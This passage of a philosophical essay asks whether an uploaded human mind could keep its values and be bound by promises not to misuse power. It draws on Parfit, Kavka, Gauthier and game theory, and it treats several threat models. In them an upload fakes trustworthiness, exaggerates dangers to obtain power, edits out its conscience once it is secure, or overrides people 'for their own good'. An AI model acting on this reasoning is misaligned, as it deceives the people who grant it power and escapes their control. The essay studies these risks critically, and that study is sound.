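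| Chance of a harmful change per subjective year | Values intact after 50 years | Values intact after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% |

If 95% of decent people stay decent over 50 years, about the length of an adult life, the risk of losing that decency is about 0.1% a year. At that rate, an upload would have a 37% chance of staying decent for 1,000 years. If 99.5% of people stay decent, the risk is about 0.01% a year and the upload's chance is 90%. It would be hard to tell from human biographies which figure is closer to the truth, and they offer no direct evidence about a life of 1,000 years.

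The calculation also assumes that everyone faces the same risk. If instead one person in ten had an unstable character, with a 1% chance of a harmful change each year, and the other nine would never change, the risk for someone chosen at random would still be 0.1% in the first year. But after 1,000 years almost all the unstable people would have changed, and the chance that a randomly chosen person had kept her values would be 90%. Choosing the right candidate would then matter a great deal, whereas it makes no difference if everyone faces the same 0.1% risk.

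Another assumption is that a harmful change is permanent. If minds that had changed also recovered at a rate of 1% a year, about 91% of all minds would have their original values at any time in the distant future. That would be less reassuring in a ruler than in an ordinary citizen, because a ruler might do something irreversible in even a decade with changed values.

Finally, the calculation assumes that drift depends on subjective time, which is plausible if people change mainly by thinking and remembering. If they change mainly because of outside events, such as wars, betrayals or falling in love, a fast upload would meet no more of these in a calendar year than its neighbours do. The upload's speed is also uncertain. The probable maximum on today's kind of hardware is five times human speed, according to the forum post on brain emulation and AI. At that speed, the upload would live only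 five subjective years in a calendar year and have a 99.5% chance of keeping its values.

### Telling drift from moral growth

Not every change in values is harmful. People who give up a prejudice usually say they have become better, and a mind that could never give one up would be a poor choice of ruler. Moral growth here means a change that the person would endorse.

It is difficult to say whether the uploaded person would have to endorse a change to her values before or after it happens. Afterwards she will probably approve of almost any change, because she will be judging it by her new values, just as a convert to a violent cult thinks he has grown. Beforehand she may reject even a good change, because she hasn't yet had the experiences that would make sense of it.

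Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that a mind has drifted rather than responded properly to new facts. The first is that it now wants something that plainly contradicts values it once stated clearly. The second is that an earlier version of the mind, if given a faithful summary of what the later version wants, would be confident that the later version had broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. The third is that the mind's conclusions depend on something it would consider irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

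Consider a cattle farmer who treats his animals well and has always said he would never force his opinions on his neighbours. He uploads, and after 200 subjective years of study he concludes that cattle suffer far more than he had believed. He now wants to close every cattle farm in the world, by force if he has to.

His willingness to use force contradicts what he used to say, but his concern for the cattle doesn't, and it extends a feeling he always had. A copy of him saved on the day he uploaded would probably be appalled to hear that he was about to ruin his neighbours, but it might be less sure after seeing the evidence about the cattle. Its judgment would therefore depend a good deal on who summarised the situation for it.

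Suppose an uploaded man changes his mind about cattle and becomes willing to use force to protect them. To check whether this depended on the order in which he read the evidence, someone could wake 100 copies saved before the change and show each the same evidence in a different order. Suppose 95 come to agree with him about cattle, but only 40 favour using force, and nearly all of those 40 read about slaughterhouses before they read about the families who would lose their living. His new belief about cattle then looks like growth, but his readiness to use force seems to depend on what he happened to read first.

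But if all 100 copies had favoured force, he would pass the test of order and still contradict his earlier promises to his neighbours, and we could not tell from the signs whether he had drifted or grown. The neighbours would lose their farms even if he had grown wiser. Crocker's second reason for distrusting himself was of this kind, because he expected to reach his conclusion about humanity's atoms by reasoning he would endorse.

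### Why an upload's values might last

A mind has good reason to protect whatever it values now. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected almost all goal-seeking systems to protect their goals from modification. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of Gandhi, who would probably refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows he would then be likely to kill some. An upload who wanted her former pupils to flourish would likewise have reason to refuse an edit that might make her stop caring about them.

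Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality requires people to take the means to their goals, but that giving up a goal never violates this requirement, because someone who has abandoned a goal no longer has it. Their argument works well for a goal that fades. It seems weaker for the pill, because Gandhi is still a pacifist while he is deciding whether to swallow it, and he can foresee the deaths. If they are right, however, an upload could give up its kindness and still be perfectly rational.

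People often let their values drift, perhaps because they have inconsistent aims or don't fully know what their aims are. A mind can also gain by changing its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives the example of an agent that makes itself always want to honour contracts, so that others will be more willing to deal with it.

An upload that wanted to keep its values would have better tools than we do. Engineers could store several copies of its saved state and correct errors by majority vote. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of an error at a particular point, the majority would be wrong there about three times in 10,000 with three copies, and about once in 100,000 with five. Storing the copies far apart would also keep a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

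Error correction can protect a stored file, but a running mind has to learn. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction can't prevent changes that come from processing new information correctly. Their solution is to keep the original mind in storage. When a difficult decision came up, its keepers would start a fresh copy, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for its judgement. The copy would have had no time to drift. But if the world had changed a great deal, the copy would have much to learn first, and whoever briefed it could influence its answer.

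They think it more likely than not that an institution run by AI could eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to, though they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are less confident about uploads. They say humans show "many unnecessary forms of value-drift", which emulations would inherit, and they expect newly designed minds to be easier to keep stable.

Immortality alone would not guarantee that an uploaded person's values stayed the same, since a mind that never dies also has longer to change. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson summarizes the philosopher William MacAskill as arguing that AIs or uploads would have forever stable values because they would be immortal. But in the passage Hanson quotes, MacAskill claims more cautiously that potential immortality and potentially rapid technological progress together make lasting values a real possibility.

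The drift calculation might not apply to an upload that kept getting better at protecting itself. Suppose its risk of a harmful change starts at 0.1% a year but halves every 100 subjective years. Its chance of keeping its values for 1,000 years is then 82%, compared with 37% if the risk stayed constant, and that chance barely falls afterward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a political version of this, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty.

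### When lasting values are flawed

Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in as a situation in which the range of values held by powerful actors has become much narrower and is very unlikely to widen again. Whether that would be good depends on which values remain. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. With no outsiders able to interfere, the regime might have lasted indefinitely, and the people living under it would have had to hope that the copies' values drifted.

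Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Most lose power in other ways, such as coups, and an army of loyal copies would prevent many of those as well.

A good person's values may also include serious mistakes. A Virginia planter in 1780 could have been honest in business, devoted to his family and sure that he had a right to own slaves. If he had been uploaded and later come to oppose slavery, a copy saved in 1780 might well have reported that his mind had gone wrong. Checking a mind against its earlier self preserves its original values, including the mistaken ones.

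Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss a reason to think that everyone has flaws of this kind. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that we have grounds to doubt some of our values because of how natural selection shaped them. For example, people may favour their own group because doing so helped their ancestors to survive, which is no evidence that outsiders matter less. Dale and Saad say that such arguments imply that human values need drastic revision. Philosophers disagree about how far the arguments reach, but decent people in the past still had important things to learn, and a decent person today probably does too.

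In the past, death has helped correct these mistakes. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly. A society whose most powerful members never died would lose this source of change. Some of them might also make themselves unable to change their minds. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to be permanently certain of his faith, and he thinks ordinary people might come under strong social pressure to make their approved opinions permanent too.

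Finnveden and colleagues observe that a powerful institution could keep even incoherent values stable by preventing progress in philosophy, so that nobody discovered what was wrong with them. They would prefer an institution that resisted every kind of change except a few that it endorsed, such as the results of a vote or of moral reflection.

An upload could try to treat its own mind that way, but it would have to let in arguments, and some of these might come from people who wanted to manipulate it. Dai points out that manipulators have an advantage, because they can easily check whether their target has started to behave as they want, whereas the target has no clear way to tell manipulation from useful discussion. Someone who believes her values are already correct can block every message that might change them, but if she thinks she may still have something to learn, blocking those messages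 would give up the chance to learn it. The uploads whose values lasted longest might therefore be the ones least willing to question them, so people who chose a candidate for her steadiness could end up with a fanatic.

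## Whether a person can promise on behalf of their uploaded self

A woman who feared what power or time might do to her could make a promise before the scan. Lorrey asked in 1999 about such a promise, which a human would make and a piece of software would have to keep. Even if everyone believed the promise, it might not bind the upload. The woman might have been unable to make it sincerely, the upload might not be the person who made it, its ideals might have changed, or the wording might not forbid anything the upload wanted to do.

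### How a promise differs from a prediction

If the schoolteacher says that she will probably treat people well after she uploads, she has made a prediction. If it proves false, she was mistaken but has not broken her word. If she says that she intends to treat them well, she has described her plans, which she remains free to change. If she says that she will cut off the electricity of any town that attacks her, she has made a threat, and the townspeople would have no reason to complain if she didn't carry it out.

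A person who makes a promise gives someone else a say in what she does. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), wrote that the person who receives the promise gains "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over her will in that one matter. That person can hold her to the promise or release her from it, but she can't release herself.

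A promise not to enslave people may add to the duty not to, even though enslaving them would be wrong without it. *The Point of Promises*, by Riedener and Schwind, gives the example of a woman who ought to go to an old friend's farewell party because of their long friendship. If she also promises to go and then stays away, he can complain that she broke her word as well as that she was a bad friend. In their view, the promise strengthens the reason she already had and stops some competing reasons from counting as excuses.

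### Why promises bind

Hume found it mysterious that anyone could create a duty just by speaking, and compared it to transubstantiation. He explained promising as a human convention. People gain from being able to rely on one another's word, so each has a selfish reason to keep promises. Upbringing and a sense of the public interest then add a feeling that breaking them is wrong. John Rawls later argued that breaking a promise is unfair, because someone who voluntarily takes advantage of a just practice of promising and then ignores its rules is free-riding on everyone who follows them.

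Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, defends a version of the view that a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints, which he contrasts with theories about social practices. Suppose the schoolteacher deliberately leads her neighbours to expect that she won't harm them. She knows they want to be sure of this, she means to assure them, she has good reason to think she has succeeded, and they all understand this. Under Scanlon's principle, she must then not harm them unless they consent or she has a special justification.

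The theories have different implications for an upload that nobody can punish. Hobbes thought that words alone were too weak to restrain ambition, and that a bargain of mutual trust bound people only where some power could compel both sides to keep it. On his account, the upload's obligation might lapse once it became strong enough to ignore the courts. On Hume's account, it would lose its selfish reason for keeping its word once it no longer needed other people, but the moral feeling could survive. For Rawls, the obligation would come from the upload having used the practice of promising to its own advantage, for instance to get itself chosen. For Scanlon, it would come from the fact that the upload's neighbours relied on it, which its new strength doesn't change.

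Scanlon's account has a problem if the neighbours, like den Otter, trust nobody. If the schoolteacher knows they don't believe her, she has not assured them of anything, so his principle would not apply. The more suspicious people were, the less she would owe them, which seems wrong. Scanlon himself discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. Liberman (2020) calls such cases "marginal", meaning that people strongly feel the promise binds but a theory has difficulty explaining why. Critics also say the expectation view is circular. The obvious reason to expect the schoolteacher to keep her promise is that she has a duty to keep it, but on this view she has no duty until people expect her to keep it.

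Hart's account handles the suspicious neighbours better. A bank can accept a guarantee from a borrower it doubts, and the borrower still owes the money. The neighbours could likewise accept a promise they did not believe, and that promise would give them a claim on the upload.

### Promising against the evidence

Suppose 100 people as decent as the schoolteacher have already uploaded and gained great power, and 30 of them have abused it. If she believes she will keep her promise, she seems to be ignoring the evidence, and if she doesn't, the promise seems insincere.

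Brinkerhoff (2021) points out in *The Promising Puzzle* that people face the same problem when they promise to stay faithful or give up smoking. Either it is sometimes acceptable to promise against the evidence, or we should not make many of our most important promises.

Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, defends such promises. He argues that when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether we can rationally believe that we will. An observer can only estimate what the schoolteacher will do, but she has to decide, and she avoids the decision if she treats her choice as a matter of statistics. In *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview with 3:AM Magazine, he describes his main example as a commitment to resist temptation.

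In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) disagree. They think responsible people who see a significant chance of failure usually promise only to try. Marušić had already raised a dilemma for this view, which *Promising to Try* sets out and then answers. If trying means resisting the temptation, a promise to try goes against the evidence as much as the original promise does. If it doesn't, the promise is too weak, as when a husband promises to *try* to be faithful and so leaves himself an excuse. In *What's wrong with promising to try?*, Marušić (2017) objects that when an action is entirely up to us, such a promise disguises a choice as bad luck. It can also unfairly burden the promisee, who no longer knows what to count on.

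That objection is strong in the case of an upload. Biological humans would get very little from a promise to try not to enslave them, because an upload that had enslaved them could still claim to have tried. But Marušić's defence covers only what is up to the person promising. The schoolteacher can decide not to give in to the pleasures of ruling, but not whether the scan will capture her conscience or whether the model of her brain will learn as a real brain does. She could therefore honestly promise, without qualification, not to seize power, but she would have to admit that she can't guarantee against technical faults. For those, she could promise precautions within her control, such as refusing to be uploaded until engineers have tested the method on other people.

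Even resisting temptation is up to her only in a loose sense, because she must decide now and the upload must resist later, perhaps after what it experiences as centuries. A married person must also keep to an earlier decision, perhaps for forty years, but can renew it every morning as recognisably the same person. Marušić's argument is also dangerous in practice, because someone who felt entitled to disregard evidence like the Swiss students' failure to meet their own standards might also think she could do without safeguards.

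### Kavka's toxin puzzle

A promise can also fail to be sincere because the promisor can't form the intention it expresses. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if a brain scanner detects, at midnight tonight, that you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and whether you are paid will be settled before the time comes to drink.

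The money is harder to earn than it looks, because once it has arrived, you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. You know this now, so you can't seriously intend to drink it. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight doesn't work either, because someone with that plan never intends to drink. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

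A candidate for uploading could face the same difficulty. Suppose an organisation will upload her only if she sincerely intends to use her power well. She is uploaded before she has to act on that intention, and nobody can take the upload back afterwards. If she is good to people only because she needs them, as Crocker said he was, she can foresee that she will no longer have that reason once she is uploaded, so she could not sincerely intend to use her power well, even if she said she did. Crocker's refusal to vouch for himself was therefore consistent with his account of his motives.

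In Kavka's story, your son suggests that you promise to drink the toxin, and make the promise to someone who won't release you from it. This would give you a separate reason to drink, but your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids such arrangements. Nothing forbids them in the upload's case. If the schoolteacher regards a broken promise as a disgrace whatever the circumstances, promising gives her a reason to keep her word that will still exist when she has power, so she can form the intention. The puzzle is a problem only for people who see no reason to keep a promise once it stops being useful.

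Some philosophers think that even a selfish person could intend to drink the toxin. David Gauthier has argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan if you are better off than you would have been had you never adopted it. Suppose that remaining biological is worth 0 to a candidate, uploading and keeping her promise is worth 80, and uploading and seizing power is worth 100. By Gauthier's test, the upload should keep the promise, because 80 is better than 0. But the upload makes its choice after uploading, when the only options left are 80 and 100. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises Gauthier's answer and a related one by Edward McClennen. An upload that accepted Gauthier's theory might keep its word on principle, but it could also become intelligent enough to find a flaw in the theory.

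### Whether the upload is the person who promised

One person cannot bind another by promising. If the upload is a different person from the schoolteacher, her promise may bind the upload no more than it would bind a stranger.

Chalmers gives one argument that an upload would be the original person and one that it would not. For the argument against, suppose that technicians scan Dave without harming him, so that there are now a biological Dave and a digital one. Most people would say that the biological one is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends, which makes the digital one somebody else. It is hard to see how destroying the original brain could turn the digital one into Dave, so an upload made by destructive scanning would be somebody else too.

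Chalmers uses gradual replacement again to argue for the other side, this time with 1% of Dave's brain replaced each month. After one month he is surely still Dave. No single month's replacement seems enough to end his existence, so he should still be Dave after 100 months, when the whole brain is artificial. If the engineers did the same work in hours, then minutes, and finally all at once, there would be no obvious point at which the replacement became too fast for him to survive.

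Chalmers is inclined to think people survive uploading, but says he would hesitate to undergo the destructive kind. The disagreement is partly about what makes someone the same person over time. In the 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cited, those who thought identity depends on psychology expected the person rebuilt elsewhere to survive, by 67% to 22%. Those who thought it depends on biology expected the person to die, by 70% to 12%.

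Parfit gives the best-known statement of the psychological view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he distinguishes two relations. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having the same belief, and it comes in degrees. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A man of sixty may remember almost nothing of being twenty, but he is continuous with his younger self because on each day in between he was strongly connected to himself the day before. On the versions of the view that Parfit prefers, a copy made by any reliable method can be the same person as the original, provided that nobody else is also continuous with the original.

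The upload could get around this problem by making the promise again in its own name when it first woke, before anyone gave it power. It would then be bound by its own word, whether or not it was the same person as the original. If it refused or asked for better terms, people would find out while they could still withhold power.

An upload that had already taken power could not easily escape the schoolteacher's promise by calling itself a new person. It would presumably have kept her savings, her reputation and the position she won by promising, and anyone who inherits a house has to accept the mortgage on it. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) suggested that if it makes sense to think we inherit our parents' commitments, it also makes sense to think that later selves inherit commitments from earlier ones.

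### Whether every copy inherits the promise

Copying raises a problem that no human making a promise has faced. Parfit discusses a related case in which someone's brain is divided and two people result, one of whom he calls Lefty. Someone who thinks that identity is a deep fact, beyond any psychological links, can argue that Lefty doesn't deserve punishment for a crime the original person committed, because Lefty did not exist at the time. Parfit thinks this view is defensible, but so is the view that psychological continuity is enough for guilt.

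If continuity is enough for guilt, it should be enough for promises. Each of 100 copies of the schoolteacher would remember giving her word, and each would then be bound by it. This works well for a promise not to kill anyone, which each copy can keep without help from the others, but badly for a promise to stay under a limit. If she promised to use no more than 1% of the world's computing power, 100 copies could each keep the promise and together use all of it. With debts, the copies would owe too much if each were bound separately. If she owed a neighbour £1,000, he would not become entitled to £100,000 when she made 100 copies.

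She would therefore need to promise something about her copies as a group. But this looks like promising on behalf of other people, since the copies will lead separate lives and may come to disagree. She can instead promise her own conduct, for example that she will not make a copy unless that copy, before it starts work, takes on the promise and agrees to share the 1% limit. Each copy would have to make the same promise about any further copies, because a single copy that broke it could produce thousands that had never promised anything.

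Some philosophers reply to Parfit that his theory of identity should not affect how we make decisions. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, describes this as a Kantian idea and argues that it fails. Even if it works for ordinary people, it helps less with copies. A person with one body has to settle on one course of action, which gives her a practical reason to treat her future self as herself. That reason applies less to copies, since each can follow a different course at the same time.

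### The Russian nobleman

Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as only "his corrupted later self".

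In middle age he does ask, and he tells her he releases her from her promise. Normally the person who received a promise can do that. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The exceptions are cases where something clouds the person's judgement, as when a smoker begs for a cigarette after asking a friend never to give him one. But the husband is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists and so can't release her.

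In this story, the wife makes the promise and the husband, whose ideals may change, receives it. When an upload makes a promise to biological humans, the one whose ideals may change has to keep it. Parfit thinks this kind of promise is weaker. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, since I can promise to help anyone. If I say that I *and all my later selves* will help you, someone can object that I can commit only my present self. Parfit finds it plausible that a commitment loses strength as the psychological connections between earlier and later selves weaken. He makes a similar claim about guilt. A man of ninety who has won the Nobel Peace Prize may no longer deserve punishment for injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty.

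This problem would be much worse for biological humans if the upload ran much faster than they do. Parfit says he has far fewer psychological connections to himself twenty years ago than to himself yesterday. A fast enough upload could live through twenty years in a week. If Parfit is right, its promise could lose much of its force before most of the people it was made to had noticed any change in their own lives.

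*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) argues that Parfit's story is inconsistent. If one self can't bind a later self, the young man has no right to sign away land that a later self will inherit. The wife has also aged twenty years. If time has produced a new self in her, she never made the promise, and since her husband's earlier self has "died", she may be his widow. Beck concludes that nobody who accepted Parfit's view could sincerely make a long-term promise.

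The complaint about the land seems answerable. The document stops the older man from keeping the estate without placing him under a moral duty to give it up, and people's decisions often limit what others will own. The complaint about the wife is harder to answer, though Parfit can say that she has kept her ideals and still regards the promise as hers. Beck's conclusion about long-term promises applies directly to uploads, since a promise that expired with each new self would be worth little. Parfit claims only that a weaker connection makes a weaker commitment, and he warns that people can talk insincerely about new selves, so nobody has to believe a bank robber who blames this morning's robbery on a past self.

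The nobleman gave his wife the power to refuse him rather than relying on his own promise to stay a socialist, and the schoolteacher could do the same with a colleague. She could leave the colleague a code that the upload needed in order to expand, and ask them never to give it to a version of her that had stopped caring about people. The colleague would then have the same difficulty as the wife. If the nobleman no longer wants to give away his land in middle age, he may have become greedy, or he may have discovered that the plan would ruin the peasants, and the promise does not help her tell which.

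### What "misuse" would mean

The most natural promise, "I will not misuse my power", is nearly empty because an upload that believed it was acting rightly would not think it was breaking its word. Crocker, who put rationality before humanity, could sincerely make this promise and later take people apart for their atoms without feeling that he had broken it. Other wordings have gaps too.

| The promise | What the upload could still do |
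|---|---|
| "I will not misuse my power." | Anything it sincerely believed was right |
| "I will do no harm." | Rule everyone gently, if it did not count lost freedom as a harm |
| "I will do what is best for you." | Take every important decision out of people's hands |
| "I will not kill, confine or alter anyone without their consent." | Buy all the farmland and name its own price for food |
| "I will obey an elected assembly." | Persuade voters to elect an assembly that agreed with it |

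A longer list of forbidden acts would close some gaps, but nobody could list everything a far more intelligent mind might think of. People usually manage with short promises because they understand what a promise is for. Riedener and Schwind call this the promise's *point*, which is the reason to act for the promisee's sake that the promisor communicates by making it. If a woman tells a friend she'll be outside the pub at eight so they can have a drink, she can't turn up at eight and leave a minute later. But if she promised to wear a red jacket so a friend could spot her in a crowd, she can wear an equally bright yellow coat, as long as she tells him in time.

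The same idea limits what an upload could offer instead of keeping its word. In another of their examples, a woman promises to meet a friend at the pub because he has had a bad week. She can't send him a record instead, even if it would cheer him up just as much, because company and music are different kinds of good and he might reasonably prefer either. Similarly, if the point of the upload's promise was to leave people in charge of their own lives, it could not take control and offer a cure for every disease in return. Some people would accept happily, but others could reasonably refuse. A promise whose stated point was people's welfare would protect them much less, so the promisor should say plainly that the point is people's freedom.

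### Who decides, and who can release the upload

An upload might come to think that the point of its promise no longer made sense. Riedener and Schwind describe a Christian, Rose, who promises her friend Sam that she will help to baptise his daughter for the good of the child's soul. Rose then reads the philosopher Feuerbach, loses her faith and decides that baptism is pointless. Riedener and Schwind think she must still help if Sam, after hearing Feuerbach's arguments, would reasonably go on believing that baptism matters. On their view, whether she must keep the promise depends on what the promisee could reasonably believe given the promisor's relevant evidence, and they set a low standard for reasonableness.

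On this view, superior wisdom would not by itself free an upload from its promise. If the upload concluded that human freedom was overrated, people who had heard its reasons could still reasonably disagree, so the promise would stand. The test is harder to apply if the reasons are too difficult for any human to follow. We would then have to ask what people would believe if they could understand the reasons, and such people might have very different minds from ours. Riedener and Schwind notice a mild form of this problem, which is why they count only evidence about the specific matter the promise concerns.

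The upload could avoid much of this by asking the promisees to release it from the promise. But a promise to eight billion people gives each of them a claim, and one person's consent doesn't cancel another person's claim. Anyone could block the release, even for a foolish reason. If the upload made its promise to a government, whoever controlled the government could release it. People not yet born could not receive a promise, although the upload could promise the living that it would respect their descendants.

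Consent to release an upload from its promise would also have to be genuine. The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that nobody should use force, manipulation or deception to get a promise accepted, and the same rule ought to apply to getting released from one. An upload that could argue better than any human might persuade nearly everyone to release it. Even if it told no lies, it would be hard to tell whether they had decided freely.

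### Breaking a promise for people's own good

Crocker's commitment to rationality need not prevent him from making a binding promise. He seems to have assumed that a rational being weighs all the reasons each time and does whatever comes out best. Riedener and Schwind instead adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an obligation includes what he calls an exclusionary reason, a reason *not to act on* certain other reasons. A doctor who has promised to keep a patient's secret doesn't weigh her promise against the pleasure of telling a good story at dinner, because the promise rules out that pleasure as a reason for telling.

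An upload's promise most needs to rule out the reason "they would be better off if I took over". A promise that allowed this reason would protect people only while the upload agreed with them. The schoolteacher could explicitly promise to keep her word even if she comes to believe that breaking it would be better for everyone. David Owens gives a reason to take such a promise seriously. He argues that if you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to decide whether you drive me, and I may want that right for its own sake as well as for the lift. An upload that broke its word for our own good might give us everything we needed and still take away the right its promise had given us.

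However, no promise rules out every possible reason for breaking it. Suppose the upload has promised not to alter anyone's body without consent. It then discovers a plague that will kill a billion people by tomorrow unless it releases a harmless virus that spreads immunity. Most people would want it to break its word. They would judge the result by values they already held, and there would be no time to ask them. In Crocker's example, by contrast, the upload would be acting on a conclusion that the people it destroyed did not share.

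The cattle farmer who uploads and decides to close every cattle farm in the world falls somewhere in between. Suppose he had promised his neighbours to leave their farms alone. Riedener and Schwind hold that a promise can't create a duty to do something immoral. A woman who promises to murder a friend's rival for a job has no duty to do it, though she may have to help the friend in some decent way, such as by checking his application. The farmer might claim that his promise was immoral too, but he promised only to leave his neighbours alone, which is different from promising to harm cattle himself. Even if he is right about the animals, he could keep his word and still publish his evidence, offer to buy the herds or pay for research into other foods. If he had centuries of thinking time to find such alternatives and still chose force, it would be hard for him to claim that he had no choice.

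## Whether others could rely on the promise, and what could make it reliable

Even if the schoolteacher's promise is sincere, well worded and binding on her upload, her neighbours still have to decide whether to let the upload have power before they can see whether it keeps its word. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement, but one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot now show that it won't.

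### The decision as a game

The simplest version has two moves. People either grant the upload power or withhold it. If they grant it, the upload either keeps its promise or breaks it. Say that withholding power is worth 0 to people, a kept promise is worth 5 and a broken one −100. If *q* is the chance that the upload will keep its word, granting it power is worth, on average,

5*q* − 100(1 − *q*).

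This is greater than 0 only if *q* is greater than 100/105, or about 95%. The answer changes with the stakes.

| Case | Power withheld | Promise kept | Promise broken | Chance of keeping needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0 | 5 | −100 | More than 95.2% |
| A broken promise is ten times worse | 0 | 5 | −1,000 | More than 99.5% |
| A kept promise is ten times better | 0 | 50 | −100 | More than 66.7% |
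| Withholding power is dangerous too | −20 | 5 | −100 | More than 76.2% |
| The upload can do only limited damage | 0 | 5 | −10 | More than 66.7% |

The fourth row might apply if only a powerful upload could prevent some disaster. An upload that wanted power would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of denying it power.

Suppose the upload gets 0 if people withhold power, 80 if it has power and keeps its word, and 100 if it has power and breaks its word. An upload with no conscience would break its promise. People who foresaw this would withhold power, so both sides would get 0, although a kept promise would have given people 5 and the upload 80.

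An upload would keep its word if it would feel more than 20 points of guilt about breaking it. But if people can't tell this upload from one with no conscience, they may turn both away. A safeguard could help by giving people better evidence about *q*, making a breach less attractive to the upload, limiting the damage, or letting people take the power back.

### When nobody can punish a breach

People often solve commitment problems by dealing with one another repeatedly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, repetition makes cooperation possible because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

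In the trust game, people might renew the upload's power every year. If the upload values next year's payoff at *d* times this year's, keeping its word every year is worth 80/(1 − *d*) in total. Breaking its word brings 100 once and then nothing, because people withdraw the power. Keeping its word is better if *d* is above 0.2, so even a very impatient upload with no conscience would behave well.

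Once the upload has a decisive advantage, people can't withdraw anything. If it then breaks its promise, it gets 100 every year, or 100/(1 − *d*) in total. This is more than 80/(1 − *d*), however patient the upload is.

Reputation fails for the same reason, except to the extent that the upload dislikes being despised. It might also want a good name among other powerful uploads, but this would protect humans only if those uploads cared how it treated humans.

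In a 2021 online discussion, one participant wondered whether people could influence a powerful AI with the threats they could still make against it, such as building a rival. Yudkowsky replied that people would also have to verify that the AI would keep its promises once they could no longer threaten it, which, as far as he could tell, was "an effective impossibility". An upload would at least have a record of behaviour from its years as a human, but that record would come entirely from a time when other people could punish it.

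The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) used this problem to explain why countries sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Suppose people and an upload that is growing stronger are dividing resources worth 100. If people attacked now, they would have a 90% chance of winning, but the fighting would destroy 10, so on average people would end up with 81 and the upload with 9. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 85 to 15. But if the upload will be strong enough next year to take 95, people have no reason to expect the split to last, so they may attack now, even if the upload is perfectly honest.

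Powell emphasised large, rapid shifts in power. If an upload grew stronger slowly, it could compensate people as it did so for what they stood to lose, but if it grew very quickly, it might have too little to offer them before they lost the ability to resist.

### The hitchhiker

Even a completely selfish person can suffer from being untrustworthy. Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, but he can pay only after they arrive. In this example, he never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly because he blushes or his voice gives him away. The driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there overnight.

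As in the toxin puzzle, he can't get around this by deciding to pay, because he knows he won't pay once he is home. He would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when breaking them would benefit him.

David Gauthier based a theory of morality on this sort of case. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, the theory holds that it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards people with the same disposition, because this brings the most benefit one can get in practice from dealing with them. Gauthier says it is also rational to act on the disposition once one has it. On this view, a selfish candidate for uploading would have a reason to become trustworthy, because otherwise people would withhold power.

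In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) objects that she would do even better to seem trustworthy without being so. Gauthier had replied that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably. Parfit answers that this shows, at most, that people benefit from being trustworthy while they are negotiating. Afterwards they would benefit from losing the disposition, even if only for long enough to break the promise.

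An upload might edit out its conscience, which few humans can switch off even for an afternoon, or start a copy that lacked one. If it had become trustworthy only to obtain power, it would have a reason to do this as soon as it had the power. An upload that cared about keeping promises for their own sake would refuse the edit, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

Parfit also argues that a disposition can be useful to acquire and still be irrational to act on. He imagines living on a desert island with a man who has a bomb and keeps using it to threaten him. To avoid becoming the man's slave, Parfit makes himself someone who ignores threats. The man then carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit gives him a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to refuse, even though he had good reason to become someone who would. An upload that agreed with him could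 accept that it had been wise to become trustworthy and still conclude that it should now break its word.

The driver in the desert also risked only some time and petrol. People deciding whether to empower an upload might be risking everything, so they would need much better evidence than a blush.

### Programs that read each other's code

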